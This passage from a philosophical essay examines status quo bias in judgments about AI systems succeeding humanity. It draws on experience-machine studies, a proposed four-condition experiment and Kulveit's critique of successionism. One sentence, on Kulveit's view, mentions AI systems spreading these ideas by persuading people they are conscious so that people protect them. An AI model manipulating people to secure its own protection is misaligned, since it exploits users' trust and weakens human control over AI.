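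The fourth choice was the colour of a new car, and the researchers found little or no bias in it. They suggest that changing the colour costs nothing and the buyer knows what the result will be, whereas someone who changes jobs may have to move house and make new friends, and might still dislike the new job. If they are right, some of what looks like status quo bias is a response to burdens and risks that participants assumed would come with a change.

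Nebel used car colours as evidence that people favour the status quo even in things nobody values for their own sake. The failed replication weakens that example, but the safety budget example can replace it, since hardly anyone values a 70–30 split between cars and highways for its own sake.

Another explanation is that people assume, often without thinking, that whatever exists is good and that whatever has existed for a long time is even better. Xiao and colleagues credit the psychologists Eidelman and Crandall with the idea that these "existence" and "longevity" biases underlie status quo bias. This explanation comes closest to Bostrom and Ord's idea of wrongly judging an option better because it is already in place. The assumption can also be a sensible rule of thumb, because something that has worked for centuries has some evidence in its favor.

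People also come to like things simply by encountering them often, and this mere-exposure effect can operate separately from the other two. In the swapped case, exposure will raise a judge's human premium but not her incumbent premium, because she has met humans all her life, whichever civilization is the incumbent in the story.

Status quo bias may also depend on how much people know about each option. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* describes an experiment in which participants did not know the odds for some options. The bias appeared when the odds were unknown for only one of the two options, even if that option was the status quo. Questions about AI succession nearly always have this imbalance.

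### Already in the machine

The closest analogue to the swapped case comes from a dispute about happiness. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse a lifetime in it, and many philosophers concluded that we want more than pleasant experiences, in particular contact with reality. But anyone considering Nozick's offer starts out in reality, so refusing it also preserves the status quo.

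De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the story. He asked students to imagine being told that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine because of a mix-up with another customer. They could go back to their real lives, or stay connected and forget the conversation. Groups of 24 students read different versions. In one, they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and in another, multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

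Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 87% of the students preferred the machine to prison and 50% preferred it to Monaco. In another version, where the only information was that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, 59% preferred the machine. De Brigard concluded that people favour whichever state they are in, so their reaction to Nozick's offer is no evidence that they value reality.

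De Brigard did not ask his students Nozick's original question. Dan Weijers asked it of students in New Zealand, and 66 of 79 (84%) chose reality (Weijers 2013, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*). If the two groups had been alike, with 84% staying in reality and 50% staying in the machine when Monaco was the alternative, at least 34% would choose the status quo both times, because the two figures exceed 100% by 34 points. But the groups came from different countries and answered under different conditions, and Weijers warns that nobody can say how much of the contrast these differences explain.

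As Rowland points out, reversing the story makes status quo bias favour the machine instead of removing the bias. The swapped case has the same limitation when we use it alone.

Weijers tried to write a story in which neither option is the status quo. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good. Participants said which would be best for him, and about 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's story.

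Most of that increase may have nothing to do with the status quo. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributed 16 percentage points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to neutralising the status quo. One of the irrelevant details was that Nozick's users come out of the machine every two years. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 9% of those who refused to plug in gave reasons such as how depressing it would be to come out. The evidence for the 12 points attributed to the status quo is weak. In a 2011 version of the experiment, 60% chose the machine for Boris when he had lived half his life in it, and 48% when he had not. That difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the 2012 version seems to have found almost no difference.

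Rowland changed the story again so that Boris would be equally happy either way and would die unless he chose. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Neither life was the status quo, so status quo bias cannot explain why nearly everyone agreed.

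| Situation | Other conditions | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| In reality | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| In the machine | Real life is in prison | 87% |
| In the machine | Real life is in Monaco | 50% |
| In the machine | Real life is unlike the one they know | 59% |
| Half of life in each | Machine is far more enjoyable | 55% |
| Half of life in each | Both are equally happy | 10% |

If reality stands for the human future and the machine for the AI future, Rowland's participants look like Cleo, who favours humans whoever was there first. But Rowland made the two lives equal only in happiness. Someone who thinks contact with reality is good in itself will judge the real life better, and can choose it with a bar of exactly 1. The succession cases rule out that explanation by stipulation.

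### Losing one's friends

Basil Smith proposed a rival explanation for De Brigard's results. Students who left the machine would lose everyone they had ever known, and they may have wanted to keep their friends whether or not those friends were real. Smith also objected that De Brigard used small groups and said little about his procedure. Smith gave his own version to a more varied group in two countries and stressed that people who left would have to start life anew. In that version, 71% stayed in the machine. His experiments suggested that the loss of relationships can make status quo bias look stronger than it is.

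Weijers tested this idea in 2018. He offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine in which they would meet only simulated people, and 42% thought they should accept. He made the same offer to another 101, but told them that all their family and friends had already decided to enter machines of their own, so they would lose touch whether or not they accepted. In this group, 68% thought they should accept. Reality was the status quo for both groups, but it was worth much less to people without their family and friends in it.

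Wanting to keep one's friends is not an error, but it is easily mistaken for status quo bias because the friends are usually part of the status quo. Similarly, a person who refuses to let AIs replace humanity may be thinking of the grandchildren she would not have. To make the comparison fair, experimenters have to give the AIs equally strong ties to one another in the swapped case, where AIs are the status quo, and make sure that participants notice those ties.

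De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias may influence these choices, and adds that risk aversion may too. More fundamentally, Smith doubts that anyone filling in a survey can think as they would if they really faced such a decision, though Weijers rejects this. If Smith is right, the problem is even worse for the swapped case, because most people can at least picture waking up from a simulation.

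### An experiment on civilizations

None of the experiments above was about civilizations. A study of succession could tell every participant that the two futures have equal expected value. It could then vary whether humans or AIs are the incumbent and whether the participant answers as a human or from an AI's standpoint, which makes four versions. The study in which language models judged software upgrades varied only the model's standpoint, so it corresponds to two of the four.

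Varying the standpoint helps because a human premium can have two sources. A participant may favour humans even when she speaks for AIs, or she may favour whichever side she speaks for. Let $\ell$ be the factor by which she favours the side she speaks for, and let $h$ now be only the factor by which she favours humans from either standpoint. As before, $s$ is her incumbent premium. The table gives her bar in each version, followed by the bars of three people who each have only one premium, equal to 2.

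| Incumbent | Standpoint | Bar | Favours incumbents ($s=2$) | Favours humans ($h=2$) | Favours her own side ($\ell=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Human | $sh\ell$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Humans | AI | $sh/\ell$ | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| AIs | Human | $s/(h\ell)$ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AIs | AI | $s\ell/h$ | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

All three people give the same answer in the top row. Adding only the bottom row would still not separate the first person from the third, which is the confusion that arose when Cleo took on an AI's loyalties. When we multiply all four bars, $h$ and $\ell$ cancel out, so

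$$s=\sqrt[4]{K_1K_2K_3K_4},$$

where $K_1$ to $K_4$ are the four bars.

Few participants could say how much better the newcomer's future would have to be for them to accept it. Researchers could instead tell each of them that it is worth, say, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 3 times the incumbent's, and find the ratio at which half of them accept. Asking different people about each version would give only group averages. If 60% of one group refused to let AIs replace humans, and 60% of a similar group refused to let humans replace AIs, we could infer only that at least 20% would refuse both. Asking the same people about every version would show who refuses both, but they might notice the pattern and adjust their later answers to seem consistent. Researchers could put the versions in random order and analyse everyone's first answer separately.

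The earlier experiments suggest some precautions. Participants should explain their choices, because that is how Rowland found that seven people had misread the question or ticked the wrong box. They should be able to answer that it makes no difference, because indifferent people may otherwise choose the incumbent. The descriptions of the two civilizations should be equally detailed, so that neither is more ambiguous. A less drastic option, such as a shared civilization, would also be useful. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, similarly compared the machine with pills that would disrupt a person's life less.

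### Why welcoming a successor may be convenient

People can also be biased toward change, and Bostrom and Ord accept that critics of enhancement may accuse its supporters of this. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) makes a more specific accusation by asking why successionism might spread even if it were false. He sets aside whether it is true, although he also says he considers it false and dangerous.

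He answers that successionism relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Expecting machines to make one's talents obsolete is sad, and thinking about extinction is dreadful. People also want to be on the winning side of history, and the past few centuries have taught them that technology usually makes life better. Successionism removes all this tension by casting AIs as our worthy heirs, which makes the people building them heroes and the future good.

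Kulveit thinks that ideologies of this kind grow out of existing ideas. One is contempt for humanity, as when Faggella wrote that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. Another is that AIs are our children, which Kulveit finds in the roboticist Hans Moravec's phrase "mind children". A third is that AI's advance is inevitable, so we can only choose whether to hasten it. He adds that AI systems may spread some of these ideas, since people may protect a chatbot that persuades them it is conscious.

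His evidence consists of quotations and a proposed mechanism. The quotations show that people express these ideas, but not that they believe them because they find them comforting. He also claims that the tension is stronger for people who are socially closer to the development of advanced AI. Researchers could test this claim, but they would have to ask the same people before and after they took jobs at AI companies. Finding more successionists inside these companies than outside would not be enough, because people who already welcome AI successors may be more eager to work there.

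Several readers objected in the comments. Richard Ngo thought it was bad form to speculate about opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and said one could write a very similar post about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about belief in AI doom, and agreed that he could have used several ideologies as examples. Another reader, who helped promote the post, wondered whether being nearly certain of doom might itself be comfortable, because further bad news then hurts less and one's own failures hardly matter.

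Another commenter argued that explaining beliefs mainly by the comfort they bring undermines nearly all beliefs, not only successionism. Kulveit answered that successionism is a special case because it does not help anyone predict or control anything, and because ethics is so difficult that people can find impressive arguments for almost any position. He added that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had in mind. One philosopher, Shiller, does defend a form of replacement at length.

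Other readers doubted the mechanism. One suspected that most successionists never feel the fear or sadness that, according to the theory, they are escaping, because they assume progress is good. Another, who argued that AI may be the best way to keep intelligent life from dying out, said he did not work in AI and so lacked the temptation Kulveit describes.

Cognitive dissonance can also be cited against either side. Xiao and colleagues list it among the explanations of status quo bias, since people like to go on believing that the choices they made were right. It could therefore lead an AI engineer to welcome successors and someone with three children to reject them.

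The swapped case offers a partial check. A person who likes new things will have an $s$ below 1 and will be quick to replace either civilization. A person who accepts AI successors because she builds AI has nothing to gain from replacing AIs with humans, so she might have a bar of 0.9 in the original case and 1.5 in the swapped case. Her $s$ would then be about 1.16 and her $h$ about 0.77, so she would appear to favour AIs over humans rather than the new over the old. Somebody who favoured AIs on principle could give the same answers.

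### Bias or conservatism?

Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small German town that had to move to make way for a mine. The authorities offered the residents several plans for a new town and would have paid for any of them. According to Xiao and colleagues, the residents chose a layout much like the old one, which had developed haphazardly over centuries and was unlikely to suit modern life. Samuelson and Zeckhauser present this as status quo bias. Cohen might have said that the residents valued their particular town, as he valued All Souls College, and saved as much of it as they could.

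The residents' choice fits both explanations. Conservatism about value gives people no reason to keep a road safety budget at 70–30, so experiments on choices like this are better evidence of bias, although Bostrom and Ord concede that irrationality is hard to prove. But showing that people are biased about budgets does not show that the same bias explains their refusal to replace a civilization, which is the kind of thing conservatism does give them reason to keep. Even the four-version experiment would measure only the size of the incumbent premium, which would be above 1 under either explanation.

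To separate a preference for the default from a preference for what exists, we need cases in which the default doesn't already exist. Suppose a spacecraft is about to start a civilization on an empty planet. Half the participants are told that its controls are set to AIs, and the other half that they are set to humans. In both cases, nothing will happen until somebody confirms one of the two options. Neither civilization exists yet, so there is nothing to conserve. If each option is more popular when the controls are set to it, people are favouring it merely because it is the default.

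Now suppose that an AI civilization has existed for thousands of years, and its founders arranged for humans to peacefully replace it next century unless somebody cancels the plan. Because replacement is the default, a conservative has reason to cancel the plan, while someone who merely favors defaults would let it go ahead. A participant who ignored the spacecraft's setting but cancelled this plan, even though the human future would be equally good, would be acting as a conservative about value rather than out of attachment to defaults.
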